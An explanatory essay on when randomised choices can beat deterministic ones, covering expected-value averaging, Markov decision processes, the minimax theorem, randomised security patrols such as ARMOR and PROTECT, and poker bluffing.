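# Can Acting at Random Be Optimal? Mixed Strategies, Expected Value and Variable AI Outputs

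## What is a randomised action, and why does it normally gain nothing?

A randomised action is one that an agent selects by giving each option a probability and then using a coin, a die or a random-number generator to pick among them. Decision theory, the study of how an agent with given aims and beliefs ought to choose, contains a short argument that randomising gains nothing. If one option is better, the agent should take it, and if the options are equally good, choosing at random is no better than taking either one.

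People and machines randomise anyway. Game theorists advise players to mix their moves, and medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random. Icard (2019) observes in *Why Be Random?* that engineers routinely add noise to algorithms that would run without it, and often get better results. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually draw each fragment of an answer at random from a distribution they have computed, so the same question can get different replies. Whether randomising can be part of the best available plan, or only of a second-best one, depends on what the short argument assumes.

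### The parts of a decision

Icard's example is a driver who reaches a stop sign at an empty junction. Driving straight through would save time, fuel and brake wear, but a patrol officer may be watching. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the case in 1996 and suggested that tossing a coin to decide whether to stop is never advisable, however natural the idea feels.

The driver has two actions, stopping at the sign or skipping it. A state is anything that affects the result of an action but that the agent neither controls nor knows. In this case, the state is whether an officer is there. The action and the state together determine the outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how good it is for the agent. The expected value of an action, also called expected utility, is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the probability of each state.

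A deterministic (or "pure") strategy fixes one action for each situation the agent can tell apart. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over deterministic strategies, from which the agent draws one to follow throughout. A behavioural strategy makes a fresh draw at each decision point. The two are the same for a single decision but can differ over several. For a driver with a week of junctions ahead, a mixed strategy might toss one coin on Monday morning to choose between "always stop" and "never stop", while a behavioural strategy would toss a coin at every junction. In both cases, as LaValle (2020) points out in *Randomized Strategies*, defining the strategy is separate from applying it, because an agent that has chosen a distribution must still draw from it to learn what to do. A deterministic strategy is the special case in which one action has probability 1.

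The draw requires a randomising device, a source of chance that is independent of the states. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, pictures a drawer full of coins, each with a known bias. Independence matters because a coin that landed heads only when no officer was about would be extremely valuable, but as a detector of officers rather than as a source of randomness. Icard also assumes that using the device takes no work. Even good pseudorandom numbers take work to produce, but the assumption strengthens the argument, because if a perfect coin that takes no work to use brings no gain, an imperfect one that takes work won't either.

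Behaviour can look random without involving a mixed strategy. Zollman says an agent mixes when, at the end of her deliberation, she prefers to be less certain of her own action than she could be. Someone who will order lunch tomorrow and has not yet thought about it is uncertain what she will eat, but she hasn't chosen that uncertainty, and it will vanish once she decides. An onlooker's uncertainty is no evidence of mixing either. Icard describes pigeons that learned to peck two keys repeatedly in the order left, left, right, right. They follow a fixed rule, but a visitor who saw only the first two pecks could not tell which key came next. Similarly, a driver who means to brake has a deterministic plan even if their foot slips off the pedal. The slip is one of the facts about the world that determine what "trying to brake" leads to, and the driver has every reason to want to eliminate it.

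### The averaging argument

In Icard's example, a driver decides whether to stop at a stop sign. The chance that an officer is watching is 0.1, a ticket would lose her 20 units of utility, and stopping loses her 1.1 whether or not anyone is watching. Running the sign has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−20) = −2, while stopping has a utility of −1.1, so she should stop. If she tosses a fair coin to decide, her expected utility is the average of the two, −1.55, which is worse than stopping.

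| | Officer there (0.1) | No officer (0.9) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | −20 | 0 | −2 |
| Stop | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Toss a fair coin | −10.55 | −0.55 | −1.55 |

The coin's values are halfway between those of the other two actions in both states, so its value in the last column is too. A biased coin also gives a weighted average of the other two actions' values, just with unequal weights. If the driver stops with probability *r*, her expected value is −2 + 0.9*r*, which is highest when *r* = 1, meaning she always stops and has no need for the coin.

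A mixed strategy combines two actions only by giving each some probability. As Zollman notes, this does not make it a compromise, so tossing a coin is not a hedge that blends some caution with some thrift. The driver who tosses will still either stop completely or not at all. Rolling through at walking pace would be a compromise, but it would be a third action with its own row in the table.

The general proof takes a few lines. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of state *s* and *U*(*a*, *s*) the utility of action *a* in that state. The expected value of the action is

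V(*a*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*).

Let a mixed strategy δ give each action *a* the probability δ(*a*). Because the coin is independent of the states, the chance of drawing *a* while *s* obtains is δ(*a*) × *p*(*s*). Summing over both gives

V(δ) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₐ δ(*a*) *U*(*a*, *s*) = Σₐ δ(*a*) V(*a*).

So the value of the mixture is the weighted average of the values of its components. Now let M be the value of the best action. The shortfall of the mixture is

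M − V(δ) = Σₐ δ(*a*) (M − V(*a*)).

No term of this sum can be negative, because no action is worth more than M and no probability is below zero, so V(δ) never exceeds M. The sum is zero only if every action with a positive probability is worth M. A mixture therefore ties with the best deterministic choice when all the actions it mixes are optimal, and does worse otherwise. In the driver's case, skipping is 0.9 worse than stopping and the fair coin leads to skipping half the time, so the loss is 0.45.

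Icard states the result in a more general form, which helps in finding exceptions. Let V be any function that assigns a value to each mixed strategy, not necessarily by expected value. Call it convex if, for any two strategies δ₁ and δ₂ and any *r* between 0 and 1,

V(*r*δ₁ + (1 − *r*)δ₂) ≤ *r*V(δ₁) + (1 − *r*)V(δ₂).

A value function is convex if a blend of two strategies is never worth more than the average of their values, weighted in the same proportions. Every mixed strategy is a blend of deterministic ones, so under a convex value function none can beat the best deterministic strategy. This applies to expected value, which is linear: a blend is always worth exactly the weighted average, and linear functions count as convex. Randomising can therefore be strictly better only if the value function is not convex. Even then it may not help, because a non-convex function can still have its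 highest value at a deterministic strategy.

### Ties

Suppose the chance of an officer were exactly 0.055. Skipping would then have an expected value of −20 × 0.055 = −1.1, the same as stopping, and so would tossing any coin in the drawer. The driver could toss a coin, but she would do just as well by choosing either action directly. A small change in the chance breaks the tie. At 0.056 stopping is strictly better than tossing any coin, and at 0.054 skipping is.

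The best-known tie in philosophy is that of Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equally attractive piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer one. Some writers have taken such cases as a reason to toss a coin, though a habit of going left would feed the donkey just as surely. Icard remarks that, from the standpoint of expected value, any way of breaking the symmetry is acceptable, random or not. Zollman, drawing on the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, goes further and denies that a coin breaks the symmetry at all. The donkey began with two equally good options, and the drawer of coins gives it infinitely many, one for every possible bias, so it now has to choose a coin.

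Montaigne thought real ties never occur, because some difference, however slight, always tempts us one way. Leibniz held a similar view, but Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser disagreed. In formal models, RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from rewards), calls ties "extremely common", because if the same action is listed under two names, then whenever one copy is best, so is the other. However common ties are, they don't strengthen the case for randomising, because the averaging argument shows that flipping a coin between tied actions does no better than choosing either one.

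An agent who maximises expected value tosses a coin only when her options are tied, so she never regrets how it lands. Zollman imagines a traveller who must choose between a quick itinerary with a tight connection and a slow, safe one. The quick itinerary is worth 1 to her if she makes the connection and 0 if she misses it. She has a 0.2 chance of being delayed and missing it, so the quick itinerary has an expected value of 0.8. She will consider tossing a coin only if the slow itinerary is also worth exactly 0.8. The toss is then as good as either booking ex ante, before she knows the result, and either booking is as good as the toss ex post, once she knows it. By contrast, an agent who strictly preferred the toss to one of the bookings would want to toss again if that booking came up.

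This fits poorly with how people behave. Zollman observes that people go out of their way to find a coin and want a fair one, although at a tie a coin that lands heads nine times in ten would serve equally well. If finding the coin takes any effort, using it has a lower expected value than simply picking an option, even at a tie. Either people who toss coins are making a small mistake, or they care about something the simple model leaves out.

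### Many decisions in a row

The driver makes one choice, but most agents make many, and each choice can change what they face next. The standard model for testing whether randomising helps over a long run, even if it gains nothing in a single decision, is the Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in one of several situations, called "states", and picks an action. Unlike the driver, who chooses without seeing the officer, the agent sees the state before it acts. It then collects a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. Later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A plan for such a process is called a policy. It may use the entire history so far, and it may randomise at every step.

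That freedom does not raise the best expected total the agent can achieve. The RL Theory notes prove that, with finitely many situations and actions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the present situation does as well as any other policy, and that the same policy does so from every starting point.

The proof applies the averaging argument in each situation, first for memoryless policies, which depend only on the present situation but may still choose at random. Let v\*(*s*) be the highest value that any memoryless policy can reach from situation *s*. Each action's score is its immediate reward plus γ times the average v\* of the situations it may lead to. A random choice among actions has the weighted average of their scores, so a single top-scoring action does at least as well. If the agent takes a top-scoring action once and then continues as well as a memoryless policy can,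 the total is worth at least v\*. If it takes top-scoring actions for two steps before continuing, the total is still at least v\*, because the second step only replaces one continuation with another that is no worse. The same reasoning applies to every further step, and each one shrinks the continuation's contribution to the total by the factor γ. In the limit, the agent always takes a top-scoring action, and the value of this policy is v\*.

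Giving a policy a long memory does not help either. The notes show this by counting how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later occasions discounted. For any policy and starting point, there is a memoryless policy with the same counts. In each situation, it takes each action in the same proportion as the original policy did there. The expected total is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so the two policies are worth the same.

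A small example from the notes makes the theorem concrete. An agent can stay where it is and earn 1 per step, or leave for a place from which it can never return and earn ½ on that step and on every later one. If it stays with probability *p* at each step, its expected total is

½ × *p*/(1 − γ*p*) + ½ × 1/(1 − γ),

which rises with *p* all the way to *p* = 1. Put γ = 0.9. Always staying is then worth 10 and leaving at once is worth 5. A mixed strategy that tosses one fair coin at the start between these two plans is worth 7.5, halfway between. A behavioural strategy that tosses a fresh fair coin at every step is worth only about 5.45, because sooner or later (and usually sooner) a toss sends the agent away for good. Even a coin that favours staying nine times in ten brings no more than 7.37.

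The figure of 5.45 fits the averaging rule, even though it is far below the halfway point, because tossing a fresh fair coin at every step amounts to a lottery over the plans "leave at the first step", "leave at the second", "leave at the third" and so on. These plans are worth 5, 5.5, 5.95 and upwards, with probabilities of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Their weighted average is 5.45, and every one of them is worth less than staying. Icard takes the general principle from a theorem that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950. If we ignore the resources that computation uses, and the number of possible inputs is finite, then every randomising machine behaves exactly like some lottery over deterministic machines, so it cannot outperform the best of them.

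The theorem about Markov decision processes is a textbook result. Jamieson teaches it in a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, include it in a formalisation for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. When the set of actions is infinite, a best action may not exist. The RL Theory notes give the example of a reward of 1 − 1/*a* for action number *a*, so action 10 earns 0.9, action 100 earns 0.99, and the rewards keep rising without reaching 1. A lottery over these actions still gains nothing, because its expected reward is also below 1 and some single action earns more.

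The theorem covers a single agent that knows how its environment works and can see its current state. The textbook chapter *Markov decision problems* warns that some of its conclusions differ from those for zero-sum stochastic games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, and attributes this to an inherent difference between problems with one decision maker and those with several.

### What the argument takes for granted

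Collected in one place, the assumptions behind these results are six.

1. The agent has one probability distribution over the states. A driver who can say only that the chance of an officer lies somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent has no single expected value for skipping. It could be anything from −0.4 to −4, and stopping, at −1.1, falls inside that range.
2. The states do not depend on how the agent chooses or on what anyone predicts about the choice. An opponent in matching pennies who learns the agent's strategy before moving violates this. Icard excludes such cases by assuming that the choice has no causal influence on the state, but he leaves room for a subtler one, in which the agent's own inclination is evidence of what a skilled predictor has already done.
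3. Value is linear in probabilities. A half chance of an outcome counts for half as much as the outcome, and a lottery has no merit or fault of its own, such as being fair or being nerve-racking.
4. The agent can carry out every deterministic plan. A plan to skip exactly 3 of the next 35 stop signs, for instance, is of no use to a driver who cannot keep count.
5. Nothing limits averages. Suppose a rule allowed the agent to take some profitable action on at most one occasion in twenty, on average. Taking it every time would break the rule, and never taking it would waste the allowance.
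6. Deliberation is free. The agent can list the options, settle the probabilities and do the sums at no cost and before the moment for action has passed.

A randomised strategy can do strictly better than every deterministic one only when at least one of these conditions fails, but such a failure doesn't guarantee that randomising helps. If the driver knew only that the chance of an officer was between 10 and 20 per cent, there would be no single distribution to work from, but stopping would still be the better action at every point in the range.

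### Jaynes's dictum and the cost of thinking

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who defended the Bayesian view that probabilities express reasonable degrees of belief, wrote in *Probability Theory* (2003), in a line that Icard quotes, that for any randomised way of doing something "there is a nonrandomized way that yields better results from the ...", though it takes more thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, cites another wording of this claim in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. When he reads that randomising has improved an algorithm, he checks the mathematics for the place where the original version was "being somewhere stupid", or for a hidden drawback in the new one.

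Following the dictum is a good habit wherever the six assumptions hold, but the dictum claims too much as a general truth. Under those assumptions, the averaging argument guarantees only that some deterministic option is at least as good, not that one is better. The clause about more thinking is also a concession, because it drops the sixth assumption.

Icard builds the first of his two reasons for randomising on that clause (the second concerns limited memory). An agent has to act at some point, and it can then only take the option that looks best so far. If that option involves tossing a coin, the agent should toss it. Further thought might have led to a deterministic choice, but the agent had no time for it. Icard calls this reason "banal but unassailable". It agrees with a remark he quotes from Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, that the need for randomisation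 "presumably lies in the imperfection of actual people".

The principle doesn't explain how tossing a coin could ever look best to an agent who accepts the averaging argument. Lack of time alone isn't enough, since a driver who has half a second but remembers the figures −2 and −1.1 should still stop. In Icard's example, a footballer about to take a penalty wants to shoot to the side that the goalkeeper leaves open, but he has no time to work out which side that will be and no figures that he trusts. Shooting left or right at random guarantees him at least an even chance of picking the open side.

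A strict Bayesian can reply that a kicker with no idea where the keeper will go should treat the two sides as equally likely, so shooting left without tossing a coin also gives him an even chance. Given the kicker's beliefs, that is correct. But his belief about the keeper may be wrong, since the keeper may have watched film of him and noticed that he goes left under pressure. Tossing a coin gives him an even chance whichever way the keeper dives, provided that the keeper cannot see how the coin lands.

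## How does randomising protect against an opponent who can predict you?

Icard treats the penalty kick as a case of matching pennies, a simple game in which a predictable player loses. Two players each put down a penny, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. If the pennies match, the first player wins 1 from the second. Otherwise, the second wins 1 from the first. The keeper is like the first player, who wants a match, and the kicker is like the second, who wants a mismatch. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player wins, the other loses.

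Two players trying to outguess each other have no reason to stop at one step of the reasoning rather than the next. A keeper who has seen the kicker go right three times may expect a fourth. The kicker may foresee this and go left, and the keeper may foresee that and dive left.

Either player can stop trying to outguess the other and instead judge each strategy by its guaranteed value, which is what it earns against the worst reply. Always showing heads or always showing tails has a guaranteed value of −1, because an opponent who knows the habit wins every round. Flipping a fair coin wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does, so it guarantees 0. If the matching player shows heads with probability *p*, she earns 2*p* − 1 on average against heads and 1 − 2*p* against tails. Her guaranteed value is the smaller of the two, −|2*p* − 1|. Game theorists call a strategy such as *p*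 = 0.6 exploitable, because an opponent who knows the bias can win an average of 0.2 per round from her.

The averaging argument doesn't apply to guaranteed values. Always playing heads or always playing tails guarantees only −1, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees 0, so guaranteed value is not convex. In their 1957 textbook, which Icard quotes, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa credited mixed strategies with not letting players "fall prey to our human frailty".

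Two players who both toss fair coins are also in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In matching pennies, no pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium, because in each of the four combinations the loser would have won by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. Each player is then indifferent between heads and tails, so it is puzzling why either would toss a coin instead of just picking a side.

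### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a solution of this kind. Let A(*i*, *j*) be what the first player wins when she uses her deterministic strategy *i* and the opponent uses his strategy *j*. Let *x* and *y* be mixed strategies for the two of them, and let A(*x*, *y*) be the expected payoff. By the theorem,

max over *x* of min over *y* of A(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of A(*x*, *y*).

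The left side is the most the first player can guarantee herself, even if the opponent knows *x* when he replies. The right side is the lowest cap the opponent can put on her winnings, even if she knows *y*. The two can differ if the players use only deterministic strategies. In matching pennies, the first player can then guarantee only −1, and the opponent can cap her winnings only at +1. With mixed strategies the two sides are equal, and the amount they share, here 0, is the value of the game.

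The French mathematician Émile Borel defined mixed strategies for symmetric two-person games in the early 1920s, but he could not prove the general result. According to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, he suspected that some games might have no value even when players mix. *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* recounts that Borel, who had posed the problem, also communicated von Neumann's first announcement of its solution to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. In 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel, not von Neumann, had founded game theory, and von Neumann disputed this.

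One of the theorem's many proofs is largely geometric. It represents each of the first player's mixed strategies as a point whose coordinates are the strategy's expected payoffs against each of the opponent's deterministic strategies. In matching pennies, heads gives the point (1, −1), tails gives (−1, 1), and mixtures of the two form the line segment between them. In any finite game, these points form a convex set, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

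The first player can guarantee an amount *t* exactly when the set of achievable points contains one with every coordinate at least *t*. If it contains no such point, then the set and the region where every coordinate is at least *t* are two convex sets that do not touch, so a flat boundary fits between them (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Borwein's *Minimax theorem* lists this separation principle among the tools for a proof. The equation of the boundary gives each coordinate a weight. No weight can be negative, because the region extends without limit in every positive direction and would otherwise cross the boundary. The weights can therefore be scaled to add up to 1, which makes them probabilities that define a mixed strategy for the opponent. Against that strategy, the first player earns less than *t* whatever they do.

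For *t* = 0.1 in matching pennies, the boundary can be the line where the two coordinates add up to 0.1. Its weights are equal, so the opponent's strategy is to flip a fair coin, which holds the first player to an average of 0. The same reasoning shows that for any *t* in any finite game, either the first player can guarantee *t* or the opponent can hold her below it. Her best guarantee therefore equals the lowest cap he can impose.

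In 1950, John Nash showed that any game with finitely many players, each with finitely many deterministic strategies, has at least one equilibrium if players may mix, whether or not the game is zero-sum. Zollman notes that many games have none without mixing. Nash matched each combination of strategies with the best replies to it, then used a fixed-point theorem to show that some combination consists of best replies to itself. Mixing matters to the proof because it fills the gaps between deterministic strategies, making the space of strategies continuous. Outside zero-sum games, however, an equilibrium need not guarantee any player a particular payoff.

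### One guard and two targets

Symmetry makes the right mixture obvious in matching pennies, but most conflicts aren't symmetric. Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 3 and 1, and can stand at only one. An attacker picks a target, and the defender loses that target's value if the guard is at the other.

| | Attack on the first | Attack on the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first | 0 | −1 | −1 |
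| Always guard the second | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Guard the first half the time | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Guard the first three-quarters of the time | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

If the guard stands at the first target with probability *q*, the defender loses 3(1 − *q*) on average when the first target is attacked and *q* when the second is. Raising *q* reduces the first loss and increases the second. The larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, at *q* = 3/4, and the expected loss is then 3/4 whichever target is attacked. The defender can't guarantee a smaller expected loss, because the attacker can randomise too. If he attacks the first target a quarter of the time and the second three-quarters of the time, the defender loses 3/4 on average wherever the guard stands. The attacker therefore usually goes for the less valuable target, which the guard usually leaves open.

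The fair coin does worse here than always guarding the first target, which is the better of the two fixed plans. Only mixtures with *q* between 2/3 and 1 beat that plan. Icard remarks that against a rock-paper-scissors opponent who will learn your strategy before moving, you can expect to do better the more random your strategy is. That holds in rock-paper-scissors because its three moves are interchangeable. When the stakes are uneven, the probabilities have to be set according to the stakes.

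A defender with fixed beliefs about the attacker still gains nothing from mixing. If she is sure the attacker is equally likely to hit either target, always guarding the first loses 0.5 on average, while the three-quarters mixture loses 0.75. Mixing helps only if the attacker may respond to what she does.

### When the opponent sees the strategy but not the draw

Often the attacker does respond, because he has watched the guard for weeks and knows *q*, though not where the guard will stand tonight. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and picks the best reply. A defender who simply maximises expected value, with no special caution, will want a mixture here if she correctly predicts that the attacker will strike the first target when *q* is below 3/4 and the second when it is above. Her expected loss is 3(1 − *q*) below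 that point and *q* above it, so *q* = 3/4 is strictly better than any fixed plan. The assumption that the states do not depend on how the agent chooses fails here, because the state is the attack, which depends on *q*.

The gain from randomising can be large. In *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013) studied an interdictor who removes a set number of links from a network to reduce the flow through it. A simplified version of one of their networks has 100 narrow trails into a village, each able to carry one smuggler's load, and two wide bridges out of it. The police can close one trail or one bridge. If the smugglers know which bridge is closed, all 100 loads cross the other, so the best fixed plan is to close a trail and let 99 loads through. If the police instead toss a coin to decide which bridge to close, and the smugglers must assign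 each load to a bridge before they learn the result, only 50 loads get through on average. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin prove that when the interdictor removes *k* links, the best fixed plan may let through up to *k* + 1 times as much as the best mixture, and that no smaller bound holds for all networks. They also prove that the best mixture does as well as an interdictor who could see the planned flow before choosing, which is an instance of the minimax theorem.

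Commitment can help even when the players' interests partly agree. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) gives this example, in which the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both players move at the same time, the leader plays *a*, which gives her more than *b* whatever the follower does. He replies with *c*, and she gets 3. If she can commit to *b* and let him see it, he switches to *d* and she gets 4. If she commits to a fair coin between *a* and *b*, *d* is still his better reply (an expected 1 against 0.5), and she gets 4.5 on average. He prefers *d* as long as she plays *a* less than two-thirds of the time, so by raising the probability of *a* towards that limit she can get as close as she likes to 4⅔. This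 works only if the follower knows the probabilities but can't see which move was drawn before he replies. If he could see it, he would answer *a* with *c*, and the fair coin would give her an average of only 3.5.

Audits and ticket inspections have the same structure. Suppose a train ticket costs 1.50, the fine for travelling without one is 100, and inspectors can check one passenger in fifty. If passengers know in advance who will be checked, the other forty-nine can ride free. If inspectors choose at random, so that everyone has a 2 per cent chance of being checked, travelling without a ticket costs 2 on average, and a passenger who cares only about money buys the ticket.

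### Patrols at airports, stations and ports

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program built on these ideas. It schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its eight terminals, as Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) describe in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*. For several types of attacker, security experts estimate the value of an attack on each target to the attacker and to the police, both when the target is covered and when it is not. The program then computes the best mixture for the police to commit to, assuming attackers will observe that mixture, and draws a schedule from it. In one illustrative set of payoffs, an attacker gains 30 at an uncovered target and loses 10 at a covered one, so he expects a loss from attacking once the chance of coverage exceeds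 3/4.

Before ARMOR, the police had tried to be unpredictable by rotating the checkpoints in a cycle with random changes, but they never put a checkpoint on the same road two days running. Jain and colleagues simulated attackers who watched for up to 100 days and looked for simple patterns. ARMOR's schedules did better against them than either a plain cycle or a random schedule that also avoided such repeats. Weighting mattered as well as randomness. In simulations with the airport's own payoff models, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams spread evenly at random gave −1.47. The fair coin in the guarding example illustrates the same point. Both simulations, however, assume the kind of attacker that the program was designed to face.

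Evidence from the airport is weaker. Checkpoints found 30 drug offences in 2008, the first full year with ARMOR, compared with 4 in the fifteen months before it. But the number of checkpoints varied over the period, and Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison. Finding drugs in cars also doesn't show that terrorists stayed away. Attacks are too rare for their number to show whether ARMOR deterred them, and a proper trial would have required alternating schedules for months while attackers adapted to both.

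Fare dodging is common enough to measure how well patrol schedules catch it. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues tested schedules on the Blue Line of the Los Angeles Metro over 21 weekdays in 2013. Pairs of officers followed schedules drawn from the computed mixture on 11 days and uniformly random ones on 10, without being told which was which. The computed schedules produced 15.52 captures (warnings, fines and arrests) per half hour and the uniform ones 9.55, a statistically significant difference. Officers overrode the uniform schedules on 8 of the 10 days to go somewhere more promising, but never overrode the computed ones.

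This is good evidence for weighting patrols towards where the passengers are, but very weak evidence for randomising them. Officers on the computed schedules also checked more people, 96.77 per half hour against 60.85, so the share of those passengers they caught was about 16 per cent in both conditions. Delle Fave and colleagues accept that riders had no time to learn the pattern in 21 days, and that permanently posting officers at the busiest stations might have done as well in so short a test. They expect such a plan to fail once passengers learn where the officers stand, but they had no time to test it.

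The best evidence that such a program removes patterns comes from the port of Boston, where the US Coast Guard has planned patrols with PROTECT since April 2011. An and colleagues compared patrol records from before and after the change. Patrols had peaked on the fifth day of the week and dipped on the second, and the dip disappeared under PROTECT. The Coast Guard also reported that the earlier patterns were gone. A team of mock attackers judged that the port deterred attacks better than before, and crews reported more illicit activity without using more boats, although they had also received better guidance on how to patrol at the same time.

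Users did not always recognise randomness. Someone at the Coast Guard complained that in 60 days no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., and the researchers had to prepare a briefing on probability. If each of the 24 hours is equally likely, 60 random start times will miss about two of them on average.

Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *AI for Social Impact* that the airport police used ARMOR for ten years, that a related program for assigning air marshals to flights was still in use, and that the Coast Guard system had spread from Boston to New York and Houston. Milind Tambe, whose group built these systems, is a co-author of all four papers. The long use is some evidence in the systems' favour, but most of the published evaluation comes from the people who built them.

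### Bluffing

Poker players hide their cards, and a bet that always meant a strong hand would reveal them. A simplified version of the game shows how often a player should bluff. Two players each put 1 into the pot. The first draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, looks at it, and either gives up her stake or bets 1 more. If she bets, the second player either folds or calls by adding 1. If he calls, her card determines who wins the pot.

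She should always bet with a winning card. If she never bets with a losing one, an opponent who knows this folds whenever she bets, so her gains and losses of 1 average zero. If she always bets, he always calls, and her gains and losses of 2 also average zero. Suppose instead that she bluffs with a fraction *b* of her losing cards. She then earns an average of *b* per hand if he always folds and (1 − *b*)/2 if he always calls. The two are equal at *b* = 1/3, which guarantees her an average of a third of a unit per hand.

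Strong poker programs play mixtures like this one across vastly more situations. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent who knew its strategy could expect to win less than a thousandth of the standard bet per hand. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of the two-player game without fixed bet sizes, and in 2019 their program Pluribus beat professionals at tables of six. The minimax theorem doesn't apply to six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results in actual games.

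A strategy that nobody can exploit wins less from a weak player than one aimed at that player's mistakes. Against someone who always shows rock, an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors breaks even on average, while paper wins every time. But switching to paper relies on the prediction that the opponent will keep showing rock, and they may have been showing it to encourage the switch.

### Where the protection stops

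Randomising protects against a predictor only if the draw stays secret. Suppose the attacker in the guarding example learns each evening where the guard will stand. He attacks the second target on three nights in four and the first on the fourth, so the defender loses ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5 on average. That is twice the average loss when the draw is secret, and worse than always guarding the first target. Once the draw leaks, a mixture is worth the weighted average of the fixed plans' guaranteed values, so by the averaging argument it cannot beat the best fixed plan. The draw could leak through a hacked schedule or a guessable random-number generator. Jain and colleagues kept ARMOR on computers with no network connection. A predictor that can foresee a person's decision, like Death in the story of Death in Damascus, might not be able to foresee a coin toss.

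In chess, both players see the whole board, and each sees the other's move before replying. You can therefore work backwards from the final positions, where the result is known. One move earlier, the player to move picks the best available result, and so on back to the opening. By the averaging argument, randomising gains nothing at any position, so a perfect chess player could publish her entire plan and do no worse. Real players do vary their openings, because their play is imperfect and an opponent who knows which line is coming can prepare for it.

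Outside zero-sum games, the equilibrium mixture and the safe mixture can differ. Suppose the attacker in the guarding example wants only publicity and values both targets equally at 1, while the defender's losses stay at 3 and 1. At the equilibrium the defender now chooses by tossing a fair coin, since any other mixture would send the attacker to one target for certain. The attacker still hits the first target a quarter of the time, and the defender still loses 0.75 on average. But because both targets are equally good to him, he could attack the first every night and do just as well, and her average loss would double to 1.5. She could still guarantee an average loss of no more than 0.75 by guarding the first target three-quarters of the time, but that mixture is no longer part of an equilibrium.

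If the attacker observes her strategy, she can do better than either. Guarding the first target slightly more than half the time makes the second more attractive to him and reduces her loss to about 0.5. But she may be wrong about what he wants. If he prefers the first target, her loss would be nearly 1.5.

Designers of patrol systems have to decide how far to trust such estimates. ARMOR's payoffs come from experts' judgements of what attackers want, and they are not zero-sum, partly because even a captured attacker may value the publicity. An and colleagues began with a zero-sum game because modelling the two sides' interests separately takes more information. Their model assumes an attacker who is more likely to choose better targets but sometimes makes mistakes. In simulations where crews carried out their patrols imperfectly, plans designed for this attacker lost less than plans designed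 for one who never errs.

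## Why play a mixed strategy if every option in it is equally good?

In the guarding example, if the attacker mixes in the equilibrium proportions, the defender's average loss is the same wherever she posts her guard. She would do just as well posting him at the first target every night, so her own payoffs give her no reason to mix.

In every mixed equilibrium, the actions a player mixes are equally good for her because, by the averaging argument, her mixture can be a best reply only if they are. The other player's mixture makes them equally good, not her own. Oddly, this means that in games like the guarding example, a player's equilibrium probabilities depend on her opponent's payoffs instead of hers. When the attacker came to value both targets equally, the defender's equilibrium mixture moved from three-quarters on one target to a half, although her own losses had not changed.

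The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 (quoted in Icard) that he found it hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin". Zollman adds that even a player who knows the others will play their parts of a mixed equilibrium has no positive reason to play hers, since infinitely many other strategies would do just as well. Game theorists have answered in several ways, most of which don't involve players flipping coins.

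### Playing safe or playing to win

One answer is that flipping a coin protects the player, since it guarantees an average payoff of 0 in matching pennies. But Zollman points out that in classical decision theory, the only aim of a decision is to maximise expected utility, so the guarantee is not a separate reason to flip the coin unless the opponent may respond to the player's strategy.

Suppose Ann wins a penny from Bob when their pennies match and loses one when they don't, and Bob shows heads 60 per cent of the time. If Ann always shows heads, she wins 60 per cent of the rounds and loses 40 per cent, for an average gain of 0.2 pennies a round. With a fair coin she averages 0, so over 100 rounds she makes 20 pennies less on average. But always showing heads is the easiest habit to exploit. Once Bob notices, he will show tails every time, and Ann will lose a penny a round, five times what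 she had been gaining on average.

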